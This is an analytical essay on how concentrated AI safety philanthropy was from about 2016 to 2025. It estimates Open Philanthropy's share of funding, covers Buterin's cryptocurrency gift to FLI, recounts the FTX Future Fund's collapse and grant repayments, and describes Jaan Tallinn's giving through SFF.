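It is reasonable to call Open Philanthropy's position a near-monopoly if it supplied at least 80% of the money each year. There is no agreed threshold, but a donor with an 80% share gives four times as much as all the others combined. Checking whether Open Philanthropy reached that share requires an estimate of what the other donors gave.

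80,000 Hours guessed that donors other than Open Philanthropy gave $30 million a year to work on the long-term future and on building the effective altruism movement. AI received a third of the total funding for those causes. If the other donors also gave a third of their money to AI, they gave it $10 million a year, somewhat more than the $8.4 million left over in the previous calculation.

Farquhar's forecast suggests a lower figure. He expected spending outside companies to total $8.4 million in 2017 from all sources (the match with the other $8.4 million is a coincidence). Open Philanthropy's installments to CHAI, MIRI, FHI and BERI totaled $4.8 million that year, which leaves $3.6 million from everyone else. The forecast probably didn't include MIRI's new cryptocurrency gifts, so $5 million is a more plausible minimum. The shares below assume that other donors gave between $5 million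 and $10 million each year.

| How Open Philanthropy's grants are counted | Its share in 2017 | Its share in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| In full, in the year of the award | 78–88% | 85–92% |
| In full, without OpenAI and CSET | 38–55% | 26–42% |
| Spread over their terms | 60–75% | 72–83% |
| Spread, without OpenAI and CSET | 32–49% | 29–45% |

If the 2019 awards are counted in full, Open Philanthropy passes the 80% test comfortably, since other donors would have had to give more than $14.6 million to bring its share below 80%. The margin for 2017 is much thinner, at $9 million. The Herfindahl index is between 0.61 and 0.79 for 2017 and between 0.73 and 0.86 for 2019, compared with about 0.57 for 2015, when Musk's pledge was 75% of the money. These ranges hold however the other donors' money was divided, because the square of the largest share makes up nearly all of the index. The combined share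 of the top two donors is unknown, since it depends on how much the second donor gave.

The result depends on one recipient in each year, OpenAI in 2017 and CSET in 2019. Without them, Open Philanthropy's share falls to about half or less in 2017 and to 26–42% in 2019. At the low end of these ranges, it may not have been the largest donor. The low figures exaggerate the fall because the list omits some smaller grants, which matter more once the largest is excluded. Adding $4 million in unlisted grants would raise the 2019 range to 43–60%, still far below 80%.

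If general support for OpenAI counts as AI safety funding when Open Philanthropy gives it, it must also count when Musk gives it. His gifts to OpenAI averaged $7.6 million a year from 2016 to 2020. Adding that annual average to the other donors' money reduces Open Philanthropy's 2017 share from 78–88% to 67–74%, and including OpenAI's remaining donors would reduce it further. If all donors to OpenAI are treated consistently, Open Philanthropy's 2017 share is therefore below 80% whether their gifts are included or excluded.

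The case for including CSET is stronger because its work was aimed at AI policy from the start and its founding grant was explicitly meant to reduce risks from advanced AI. With CSET included and grants spread over their terms, Open Philanthropy's 2019 share is 72–83%, or 60–75% without the last OpenAI installment, which made up $10 million of Open Philanthropy's $25.1 million that year. Open Philanthropy was clearly the dominant donor, but "near-monopoly" describes only how much it awarded in 2019, not how much recipients had available to spend.

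Some recipients depended on Open Philanthropy more than the field as a whole did. CSET could not have opened at close to its size without Open Philanthropy, and Russell would not have announced his center without substantial new money, for which Open Philanthropy knew of no other likely source. MIRI, by contrast, had relied on individual gifts for years. A researcher who needed a few tens of thousands of dollars could apply to the LTFF, but someone hoping to found a large institute had almost no other funder to approach.

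### The edges of the period

Which donor ranks first in 2016 depends on the method used. Open Philanthropy awarded at least $6.1 million that year, and Farquhar counted $4.96 million in spending outside companies. If other donors had paid for all of that spending, Open Philanthropy's share of the combined $11.0 million would be 55%. Removing the part of the spending paid for by Open Philanthropy or from FLI's 2015 awards would raise that share.

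Measured by spending, Musk was still ahead of Open Philanthropy in 2016, with 39% of the $4.96 million total compared with 25%. Open Philanthropy's share was $1.25 million, made up of $0.5 million for MIRI, about $0.38 million for its part of the work under FLI's 2015 grants, and $0.37 million for CHAI. CHAI's grant came at the end of August, so only about four months of it falls in 2016. Open Philanthropy took the lead by awards in 2016 and by spending in 2017.

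By 2021 Tallinn was a much larger donor. The *Timeline of AI safety* puts his giving that year at $15 million to $20 million, much of it for AI safety and most of it through SFF, and attributes the increase to the rising price of ether and a pledge he made in 2020. If he had been the only other donor and all his money had gone to AI safety, Open Philanthropy's $58.9 million would have been 75% to 80% of the total. Without CSET, Open Philanthropy's listed awards come to $12.0 million, all to CHAI. That is less than Tallinn gave, although Open Philanthropy's unlisted grants that year may well have made up the difference.

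Neither figure includes the large cryptocurrency gifts of 2021. The gift to FLI alone was worth about eleven times the total of the Open Philanthropy awards listed for that year.

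## The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave tokens to FLI, which recorded them at $665.9 million. On May 12 of that year, he gave MIRI 1,050 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, worth $4,378,159. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor also gave MIRI $15,592,829, the largest donation in its history.

The anonymous donor had given MIRI $1.01 million in ether in 2017, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the donor's 2021 gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. MIRI compared this to a multi-year grant.

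MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, so the yearly allowance covered between a third and a half of its budget. MIRI says it did not need to raise money for several years because of the major gifts it received in 2020 and 2021 and its smaller research program. It next held a fundraiser in December 2025. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the fundraiser raised $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million, and Moskovitz later gave $10 million.

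### From token price to usable money

FLI records a gift at its fair value on receipt, according to its *Financial Statements* for 2025. For a traded token, that is normally the day's market price multiplied by the number of tokens. The market price reflects recent trades, which may be small, and selling a very large holding can push it down.

Buterin's gift to an Indian Covid relief fund that May illustrates the problem. He gave over 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and other "meme tokens", cryptocurrencies that began as jokes. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*, reported an estimated value of $1.2 billion. A commenter on the forum post *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell* put it at $1 billion and noted that the tokens' value had dropped sharply once the news spread, so the final benefit to the charity was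 unclear.

MIRI avoided this uncertainty for the anonymous gift by reporting the proceeds from selling the tokens, about $5,196 per token. FLI reported its gift's value at receipt, so the losses appear separately in its accounts. The 2021 figures below come from FLI's tax return as republished by Intellispect, and the 2022 loss comes from FLI's *2023 financial statement*.

| FLI's non-cash gifts | Amount |
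|---|---|
| Value recorded in 2021 | $665.9m |
| Loss on asset sales in 2021 | −$123.6m |
| Value after the 2021 loss | $542.3m |
| Investment loss in 2022, including unsold assets | −$150.8m |
| Value after both losses | $391.5m |

The losses come to 41% of the recorded value. They probably include some losses on investments that FLI bought with the proceeds, so $391.5 million may not be what the tokens sold for. The name of the donor of the $665.9 million does not appear in the return. The calculations below assume that all of it came from Buterin, whom FLI calls its largest donor by far.

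### Where FLI's money went

In mid-2021 FLI announced a $25 million program of multi-year grants to reduce existential risk, and credited Buterin and "the Shiba Inu community" with making it possible (Gilgallon 2021, *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*). The program equaled less than 4% of the recorded gift.

FLI also named its AI safety fellowships after Buterin. The first group, in 2022, had eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* lists the terms of a later round: five years of tuition and fees, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities, and $10,000 a year for research expenses. On those terms, stipends and research expenses for eight students would total up to $2 million over five years. According to Manifund, FLI has since paused the PhD fellowship while it reassesses the program,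 and isn't taking applications in fall 2026.

Most of the money went elsewhere. FLI's accounts show $372.7 million in grants to charitable organizations in 2022 but don't list the recipients. FLI's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) omits that total and describes a selection of five grants worth $3.7 million, including $1 million for CSER at Cambridge and $450,000 for an AI policy program at Berkeley.

At least part of the rest probably went to the Lightcone Foundation, a grantmaking charity formed in 2022. All four of its directors, including Jaan Tallinn, also sit on FLI's board. Its first tax return, republished by Siviq, shows that it received $162.6 million from related organizations. If all of that came from FLI, it was 44% of FLI's 2022 grants. That would leave about $210 million, and the five published grants account for very little of it. Lightcone paid $10 million into a donor-advised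 fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022 and held $147.7 million at the end of the year. FLI had sent the same community foundation $10 million in 2021.

Some of this money has since returned to FLI. In 2025 FLI received $45.2 million from Lightcone, more than 99% of its revenue that year. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* list $21.05 million in donated investments for 2024, but an earlier version of its finances page lists only $85,000 from individual and new donors. The investments therefore probably came from a related body too, and another $4.25 million in 2023 may have as well. If Lightcone supplied all three amounts, it has given FLI $70.5 million, nearly half of what it held at the end of 2022.

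Manifund's Trace database draws on FLI's grant list and on the tax returns of both FLI and Lightcone. If FLI sent a dollar to Lightcone, received it back and then granted it to a research group, that dollar could appear in the database three times.

The last column below is an estimate of how much FLI used. It leaves out the $10 million sent to the community foundation in 2021 and all 2022 grants except the five published ones.

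| Year | Grants in FLI's accounts | FLI's other spending | Counted as used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.5m | $2.5m | $6.1m |
| 2022 | $372.7m | $6.3m | $10.1m |
| 2023 | $9.2m | $7.1m | $16.3m |
| 2024 | $7.3m | $10.1m | $17.4m |
| 2025 | $26.7m | $19.5m | $26.5m–$46.2m |

The 2025 figure is a range because the grant records are incomplete. FLI's public list for that year has eight grants totaling $7.08 million, about a quarter of the grant total in its accounts. The remaining $19.6 million isn't itemized and could include transfers to related bodies, so the lower figure omits it.

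The largest grant on the list is $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. The second largest is $1.95 million in general support for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit working on research and policy (FLI, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026). HITRECORD received $1 million for digital content about AI's risks, and the other five grants range from $129,000 to $550,000. FLI's *2025 grants* also includes a project by an institute that studies marriage and child well-being, on protecting families' interests as AI develops.

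FLI's spending on its own work has grown faster than its published grantmaking. In 2022 it spent roughly $440,000 on advocacy in the European Union, where it pressed lawmakers to cover general-purpose AI systems in the AI Act. By 2025 it was spending $5.8 million on media and outreach and $5.0 million on personnel. This spending counts as AI safety funding to the extent that it pays for AI safety work, just as a gift to MIRI counts when MIRI spends it on its own staff.

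### The largest donor's share in 2021

The last column totals $76.4 million to $96.0 million. Three deductions bring this closer to the amount of Buterin's gift that went to AI safety. FLI gave $3.25 million to the Improve the News Foundation for "truth-finding tools" and $1.1 million to Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity project. FLI also received about $5.4 million in cash from other donors over the five years, including $4 million from Musk. Subtracting these amounts leaves $67 million to $86 million.

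That range could be too high or too low. It still includes FLI's work on nuclear war and other risks, whose cost is unknown, but omits any grants that the donor-advised funds or related bodies made directly.

The 2021 shares are based on giving by Buterin and four other donors. Open Philanthropy listed $58.9 million in awards, Tallinn gave about $17.5 million (the midpoint of his estimated giving), MIRI's anonymous donor gave $15.6 million and Musk gave $4.0 million, for a total of $96.0 million. Buterin's $4.4 million gift to MIRI raises the total to $100.4 million, excluding his gift to FLI.

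| How Buterin's FLI gift is counted | Buterin's share | Open Philanthropy's share | Top-two share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its recorded value | 87% | 8% | 95% | 0.77 |
| Not at all | 4% | 59% | 76% | 0.40 |
| Only what FLI used by 2025, credited to 2021 | 43–49% | 32–35% | 78–80% | 0.33–0.35 |

For the first row, Buterin's total is $665.9 million + $4.4 million = $670.3 million, or 87% of the $766.3 million. His share depends little on the valuation. It is 85% if the $665.9 million is replaced with the $542.3 million left after the 2021 loss, and 80% if it is replaced with the $391.5 million left after both losses.

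In the second row, Open Philanthropy is the largest donor, at $58.9 million out of $100.4 million. McAleese also leaves out the $665 million, but his "Other" category includes $25 million for FLI, the size of its 2021 grants program. Adding that $25 million to the second row as Buterin's money lowers Open Philanthropy's share from 59% to 47% and raises Buterin's from 4% to 23%.

In the third row, Buterin is first again, with $71 million to $91 million. His lead is much less certain than in the first row because the $58.9 million listed for Open Philanthropy leaves out other AI grants it made in 2021. His rank also depends on how much of FLI's work was AI safety. He passes Open Philanthropy's listed awards only if more than $54.5 million of the FLI gift counts as AI safety, which is 8% of the gift's recorded value but 82% of the low estimate of what FLI used.

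The third row counts five years of spending in a single year. Counting all donors' money in the year recipients could use it gives Open Philanthropy 56% of the 2021 total and Buterin at most 12%. That total is $61.6 million: $34.4 million from Open Philanthropy's awards spread over their terms, $17.5 million from Tallinn, Buterin's gift to MIRI, about $2.8 million that FLI used apart from the Improve the News grant, and the $2.5 million of the anonymous gift that MIRI could spend that year.

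By every method, Open Philanthropy's share was smaller in 2021 than in 2019, when it was 85–92% counting grants when awarded and 72–83% spreading them over their terms. The equivalent shares for 2020 are unknown. Part of the fall came from MIRI's anonymous donor and Tallinn's larger giving, so it doesn't depend entirely on how FLI's endowment is counted.

### When to count an endowment

One reason to count the gift in 2021 is that Buterin gave up control of the money that year. He attached no conditions, and FLI says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Its directors decide how fast to spend the money, so later spending is a poor measure of his generosity. Counting the gift when FLI received it also matches the practice of crediting all five years of Open Philanthropy's CSET grant to 2019.

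An endowment can also matter before anyone spends it. FLI could plan years ahead, raise almost nothing from new donors and turn down money from AI companies. A count of spending alone would leave out that independence, which FLI gives as a reason for having an endowment.

One argument for counting Buterin's gift when FLI uses it, rather than when FLI receives it, is that money in reserve doesn't pay researchers. Unlike a grant to CSET or CHAI, the gift also had no fixed purpose, and FLI could have used all of it for work on nuclear weapons. Counting it on receipt also makes Buterin's share of the field's money fall from 87% in 2021 to almost none in 2022, when FLI received $21,898 in donations but used more of his money than the year before.

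Counting FLI's endowment on receipt also exaggerates Buterin's share, because the figures for Moskovitz and Tuna count grants to AI safety organizations and leave out the money held in Good Ventures. Unlike Moskovitz and Tuna, who still control their foundation, Buterin doesn't control FLI. That difference affects whether to name Buterin or FLI's board as the source of a later grant, but it is a weak reason to count the money before it funds any work.

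For comparing annual funding, it is therefore better to count the endowment in the years FLI spends it. The recorded value shows how much one donor set aside in 2021. However, counting the money when it is spent requires complete spending records, and FLI's accounts do not show who received about $210 million.

In his breakdown for 2024, McAleese estimated FLI's grants at $5.0 million, but FLI's accounts show $7.3 million. Using the higher figure would lower Open Philanthropy's share of nongovernment money from 63% to 61%. Counting all $17.4 million of FLI's spending would lower it to 56% and give Buterin's endowment about 15%.

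Whether FLI looks like a major or minor funder in 2025 depends on which figure is used. Manifund leaves FLI out of the Bulletin's main table. Among the funders with a 2025 figure there, FLI would rank seventh by its $7.08 million in published grants, fifth by the $26.7 million in its accounts, and third by its full spending of $46.2 million, behind Coefficient Giving and Longview.

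## The FTX Future Fund's entry and collapse, 2022 to 2023

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Bankman-Fried was the main source of the money, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), so the fund's grants count as coming from one donor. The fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

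By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them and about $20 million, or 15% of the money. At that proportion, the fund's minimum planned spending would have provided $15 million for AI safety in a year, and its maximum about $150 million. The higher figure is twice what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI in 2022 and would have made Bankman-Fried the field's largest donor.

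### Regrantors, an open call and staff grants

The fund gave outside grantmakers, called regrantors, their own budgets. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* describes a first group of 21 who worked part-time, with budgets typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars. In April the fund expanded the program to include more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets as small as $100,000, and more than 60 people who could recommend grants but had no budget. Staff screened each proposal for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants, and part of that pay depended on whether it later backed the projects they had found. The fund set aside more than $100 million for this trial, and regrantors had used about $31 million of it by mid-June.

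Anyone could apply through the open call, which ran for three weeks from February 28. It drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 69, or about 4%. Staff thought they could produce more than twice as much value per hour with their other work and had no plans to repeat the call soon.

Staff also made 25 grants on their own initiative, averaging $2.9 million each.

| Channel | All grants | AI grants | AI's share of the money | Average AI grant |
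|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 ($31m) | 60 ($11m) | 35% | $183,000 |
| Open call | 69 ($27m) | 15 ($5m) | 19% | $333,000 |
| Staff | 25 ($73m) | 1 ($5m) | 7% | $5m |
| Total | 262 ($132m) | 76 ($20m) | 15% | $263,000 |

The fund rounded its figures, so the columns don't add up exactly. Regrantors made four-fifths of the AI grants but supplied only about half of the AI money. The one staff grant was probably the $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant called Elicit. That grant was as large as all 15 AI grants from the open call combined.

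Regranting spread the Future Fund's grant decisions among more than a hundred people, but the money still came from one source. Regranting therefore did not change the largest donor's share of funding, and it did not protect recipients when FTX collapsed and every regrantor's budget disappeared at once.

### From $20 million to $32 million

The Future Fund had awarded $160 million across all causes by September 1, 2022, according to Kahn's Fortune article, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022). McAleese estimates that $32 million had gone to AI safety by August 1. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a similar figure from the New York Times, $30 million set aside for AI safety.

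These totals are hard to reconcile with the fund's own count for June. The fund added about $28 million in grants over the summer, while the AI figure rose by $12 million, which would mean that 43% of the new money went to AI, nearly triple its share weeks earlier. It is more likely that McAleese counted some grants that the fund had listed under other headings, such as effective altruism. In that case, $20 million is too low even for June.

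### The Anthropic investment

FTX also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. That is more than fifteen times McAleese's estimate of the fund's AI safety grants. Adding the investment to those grants would bring FTX's share of 2022 funding to about 85% and reduce Open Philanthropy's to 11%.

FTX's investment doesn't belong in the count because FTX received shares in return, while a grant to a nonprofit brings the donor no such return. After the bankruptcy, the shares belonged to the estate, which gathers a failed company's assets to repay the people it owes. In 2024 the estate sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, according to the New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). The shares it sold had originally cost about $333 million, so the estate made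 about $550 million on them, which helped repay FTX's customers.

Anthropic also used its investors' money to build and run AI models, and only part of its work was safety research.

### Open Philanthropy's share in 2022

In 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded at least 47 grants totaling $72.3 million to reduce risks from advanced AI. The largest were $14.5 million for a group of projects on aligning deep learning systems, $13.3 million for research at MIT on trends in AI, and $10.7 million for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies alignment.

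SFF gave roughly $18 million to all causes that year, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. If two-thirds went to AI safety, the proportion McAleese found for 2024, SFF gave the field about $12 million. FLI used about $10 million of Buterin's endowment. A further $3 million is a rough allowance for individual donors, including those who gave through the LTFF. Together, these donors gave about $25 million.

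| FTX money counted | Open Philanthropy's share | FTX's share | Top-two share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0% | 87% | 0.58 |
| $20m, the fund's figure for June | 62% | 17% | 79% | 0.43 |
| $32m, McAleese's figure for August 1 | 56% | 25% | 81% | 0.39 |

In the last row, Open Philanthropy's share is $72.3 million / ($72.3 million + $25 million + $32 million), or 56%. The top-two share changes less than the largest-donor share because FTX replaces Tallinn as the second-largest donor. Using the August figure instead of the June one slightly raises the top-two share but lowers Open Philanthropy's share and the index.

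The $25 million is the least certain number in the calculation. It drops to $15 million if none of FLI's work counts and rises to $31 million if all of SFF's grants were for AI safety. Across that range, Open Philanthropy's share is 70% to 83% without FTX and 53% to 61% with the August figure for FTX. FTX's entry therefore lowers the share by about 17 to 22 percentage points.

FTX awarded its $32 million in about five months, so comparing it with a full year of Open Philanthropy's awards understates how large FTX had become. FTX's share of the two funders' total is 31% with Open Philanthropy's full-year awards, but 35% with only the $59.3 million that Open Philanthropy awarded from January to August.

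The first row also assumes that Open Philanthropy would have given the same amount without FTX. The Future Fund's staff thought other funders would otherwise have supported most of the best projects they funded on their own initiative. If Open Philanthropy would have funded some of them, its share without FTX would have been above 74%.

Open Philanthropy came close to a monopoly in 2017 and 2019 only because of one very large grant in each year. Its share in 2022 depended much less on its largest grants. Excluding FTX, that share was 74%. It falls to 70% without Open Philanthropy's largest grant and to 57% without its three largest.

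Spreading grants over their terms also makes little difference. Earlier awards to CSET and CHAI add $26.4 million to 2022. The terms of most of that year's new awards are unknown, but if they averaged two years, half of the $72.3 million would fall in 2022, bringing the total to $62.5 million. Open Philanthropy's share would then be 71% without FTX and 52% with FTX's August figure.

### The collapse

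In early November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported on ties between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they wrote that they expected the fund to break many of its grant commitments, and they condemned any deception by FTX's leaders. Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud.

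According to ABI's summary of a Reuters report, some recipients never got the money they expected, while others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to. At least 20 researchers at top universities had grants of more than $100,000 each, and university projects had received over $13 million. One of the larger AI grants was $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell.

Published awards were not always paid in full. The Future Fund pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes research and data on global problems, but the site's founder told Kahn that its trustees turned the offer down after making their own checks. Bankman-Fried's family foundation awarded $5 million to the news organization ProPublica, which received the first installment in February 2022, but the foundation put the installments due in 2023 and 2024 on hold. Neither grant was for AI safety, but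 AI grants with installments could also go partly unpaid, and the Future Fund's June totals include awards whether or not it had paid them.

### Returning the money

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human interests, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) concluded that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if the law allowed ARC to keep it. ARC still had most of the grant, and other supporters were willing to replace it. It considered the question harder for organizations that had already spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started. ARC set aside the full amount but said it might reconsider if FTX's customers unexpectedly got everything back. By 2024 the customers looked likely to recover their losses, but ARC still returned the grant to the FTX estate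 that year, minus its legal and administrative costs.

The estate also looked into $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and trains people for the field. That is about a fifth of McAleese's $32 million. It is unknown how much of the $6.5 million the center kept.

The largest known settlement involved Effective Ventures, then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and several other projects. In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that its British and American charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. Other donors agreed to cover part of the cost. A commenter on *habryka's quick takes* thought the American charity had probably settled because it had no workable defense for the 2022 payments.

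Very little of that settlement was AI safety money. Most of what the American charity repaid had gone to the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. About $750,000 had gone to the LTFF, which has spent roughly half its money on AI. BERI also settled and returned all its FTX funds.

McAleese's $32 million includes some money that recipients later returned. His August 1 cutoff doesn't exclude all of it, because Effective Ventures repaid the money it received throughout 2022.

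Small recipients were much more likely to keep their grants. The estate had until November 2024 to sue for their return, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. After that, recipients were probably safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. Recipients outside the United States might still face claims under local law, and one in New Zealand planned to wait out a six-year limit there.

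Most small grants weren't worth a lawsuit. A commenter on the Effective Ventures announcement said the estate's senior lawyers charged $2,000 an hour. At that rate, $33,000 would pay for about 16 hours of work. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes a grant of that size. The recipient had spent most of it on the intended work, still had about $6,000 when the deadline passed, and decided that keeping that money would be wrong. Another recipient gave an entire small grant to global health and poverty charities, so the money neither returned to the estate nor funded AI safety.

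### The 2022 share on money recipients kept

There is no public list of what each AI safety recipient kept, so the total can only be given as a range. The upper end is $30.8 million, which is what the other recipients in McAleese's count kept if only ARC returned anything.

The other extreme case is that everyone with a grant of at least $500,000 returned all of it and everyone with less kept everything. In the fund's June figures, grants under $500,000 made up about 29% of the money from regrantors and 44% of the money from the open call. If the same proportions held for AI, these smaller grants were worth 0.29 × $11 million + 0.44 × $5 million, or about $5.4 million. That is roughly a quarter of the fund's AI money in June, and a quarter of $32 million is about $8 million.

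| Recipients that returned their AI grants | FTX money kept | Open Philanthropy's share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC only | $30.8m | 56% | 0.39 |
| ARC and the Center for AI Safety | $24.3m | 59% | 0.41 |
| All with grants of $500,000 or more | $8m | 69% | 0.50 |

The middle row assumes that the center repaid all $6.5 million and that McAleese had counted the full amount, though he may have missed some. It also omits BERI's repayment, whose size is unknown.

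Open Philanthropy's share on this basis is between 56% and 69%, and probably nearer the middle than either end. Some large recipients returned their money, but others had already spent theirs, and the estate had to weigh the cost of pursuing each one. If many small grants were never paid, the share could be above 69%, but it cannot exceed the 74% it would have been without FTX.

The two largest donors account for about 80% of funding in all three rows. When recipients keep little of FTX's money, Tallinn is again the second-largest donor, and his share of the smaller total nearly replaces FTX's.

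### How other donors responded

Open Philanthropy appears to have replaced some of the lost grants. In November 2022, it awarded ARC $1.25 million over two years, the same amount ARC had decided to return. It also gave the Center for AI Safety $5.16 million that month, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022). Neither award record mentions FTX, but the timing and the amount for ARC make replacement likely, at least in ARC's case. Counting both of ARC's grants in full gives $2.5 million, twice what ARC had to spend.

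Open Philanthropy made 16 of its 47 AI grants for the year in November and December, about twice as many as an even pace would produce. They totaled $12.3 million, or 17% of the year's money, which is almost exactly a two-month share. The grants went to more recipients than usual for those months, mostly in smaller sums, and did not come close to replacing the $32 million.

Open Philanthropy had aimed to double its 2021 giving in 2022 and triple it by 2025, but a fall in the stock market led it to scale back those plans midway through 2022, months before FTX failed. It still recommended more than $650 million in grants across all causes that year, up from about $400 million in 2021. It expected to pass $700 million in 2023 but no longer had definite goals for later years.

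A shortage of staff also limited Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, and its teams for AI governance and for training new people were also understaffed. It was hiring for 16 positions working on catastrophic risks. More money from Moskovitz and Tuna would not have replaced FTX's grants quickly, because FTX had relied on more than a hundred regrantors to find and judge small projects.

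Many of those projects turned to the LTFF. At the end of 2022, it raised its standards to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. It spent about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023 and had only $993,000 in reserve on July 3, according to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023). The LTFF hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year.

At the same time, the LTFF was trying to become less dependent on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its money in 2022 by the fund's own count. Open Philanthropy stopped giving to it directly and offered instead to add $2 for every $1 from small donors for six months, up to $3.5 million. In the short run, this could increase the LTFF's dependence, because if small donors gave the $1.75 million needed to claim the full match, Open Philanthropy would provide two-thirds of the combined $5.25 million.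 The longer-term benefit depended on whether those donors kept giving after the match ended.

Tallinn increased his giving the most. SFF granted $21 million in the first half of 2023, more than in all of 2022, and expected to grant another $9 million to $21 million in the second half. Some of his money also went through Lightspeed Grants, one of several small funds that opened in 2023. Lightspeed received about 600 applications for a first round of roughly $5 million.

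By mid-2023, grantmakers had begun to describe a shortage of money. The alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote in July that for years they had mainly lacked good projects and people to fund, but that this had reversed in the previous month or two. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* also reported that money had become tighter, and attributed this only partly to FTX. The field had grown from roughly 20 full-time technical researchers in 2016 to about 300 in 2022, so there were more people to support.

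### One large donor or two in 2023

McAleese's figures for 2023 put Open Philanthropy at about $46 million, SFF at $30 million and the LTFF at $4.3 million. The last column below adds the $16.3 million that FLI used from its endowment that year.

| Source | Amount | Share of the three funds | Share with FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46.0m | 57% | 48% |
| SFF | $30.0m | 37% | 31% |
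| LTFF | $4.3m | 5% | 4% |
| FLI | $16.3m | n/a | 17% |

The two largest of the three funds made 95% of their combined AI grants, and the Herfindahl index is 0.47. Including FLI lowers these figures to 79% and 0.35. Both calculations count each fund as a separate donor, but Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1 million in 2023, equal to 46% of what the LTFF granted. Attributing 46% of the LTFF's AI grants to Moskovitz and Tuna adds about $2 million to their total and raises their share to 60% among the three funds, or 50% with FLI.

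Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Future Fund together awarded $116 million in 2022. The remaining two awarded $76 million in 2023, a drop of 35%. This is close to the 30% decline that McAleese had projected in July 2023 for the field's main funders. The loss of FTX's $32 million accounts for most of the drop. Open Philanthropy's total fell by $26 million, and SFF's rose by an estimated $18 million.

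Part of the apparent fall in Open Philanthropy's funding may be due to differences in how the two figures were compiled. The $72.3 million for 2022 uses Open Philanthropy's own category for AI, which includes policy research that McAleese may have left out of his $46 million. He may also have missed awards that Open Philanthropy published late.

The $30 million figure for SFF's AI safety giving may be too high. SFF expected to give $30 million to $42 million to all causes in 2023, so $30 million would be 71% to 100% of its giving. If AI safety received two-thirds of the lower total, SFF gave the field $20 million. Open Philanthropy's share of the three funds' combined AI safety giving would then be 65%, and SFF's would be 28%.

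Even so, funding was less concentrated in 2023 than in 2019. In 2019, all other donors combined gave at most about a sixth as much as Open Philanthropy. In 2023, Tallinn's fund alone gave between two-fifths and two-thirds as much. The Herfindahl index was at least 0.73 in 2019, equivalent to at most 1.4 equal donors. The 2023 index, including FLI, was equivalent to 2.8.

With FLI included in both years and FTX left out, Open Philanthropy's share fell from 74% in 2022 to 48% in 2023. The field became less concentrated partly because Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, gave less and partly because SFF, the second largest, gave more. The two changes had similar effects. If Open Philanthropy's awards had stayed at $72.3 million while everyone else's changed, its share would have been 59%. It would also have been 59% if SFF's awards had instead stayed at $12 million.

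It is safer to say that 2023 had two large donors than that the two were nearly equal. These corrections change the size of the gap between them but not which donor gave more. The gap widened again in 2024.

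## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2019 to 2026

Tallinn was the second-largest donor to AI safety in 2023 and 2024. He is an Estonian programmer who made his first fortune as a co-founder of Skype, then invested in cryptocurrency and technology companies, including Anthropic. His fortune is probably much larger than an older estimate of about $900 million. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, values just one of his company stakes at $2 billion to $6 billion or more.

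In *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn committed to giving at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether in each year from 2020 to 2024. He reported the results in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022), *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024) and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025).

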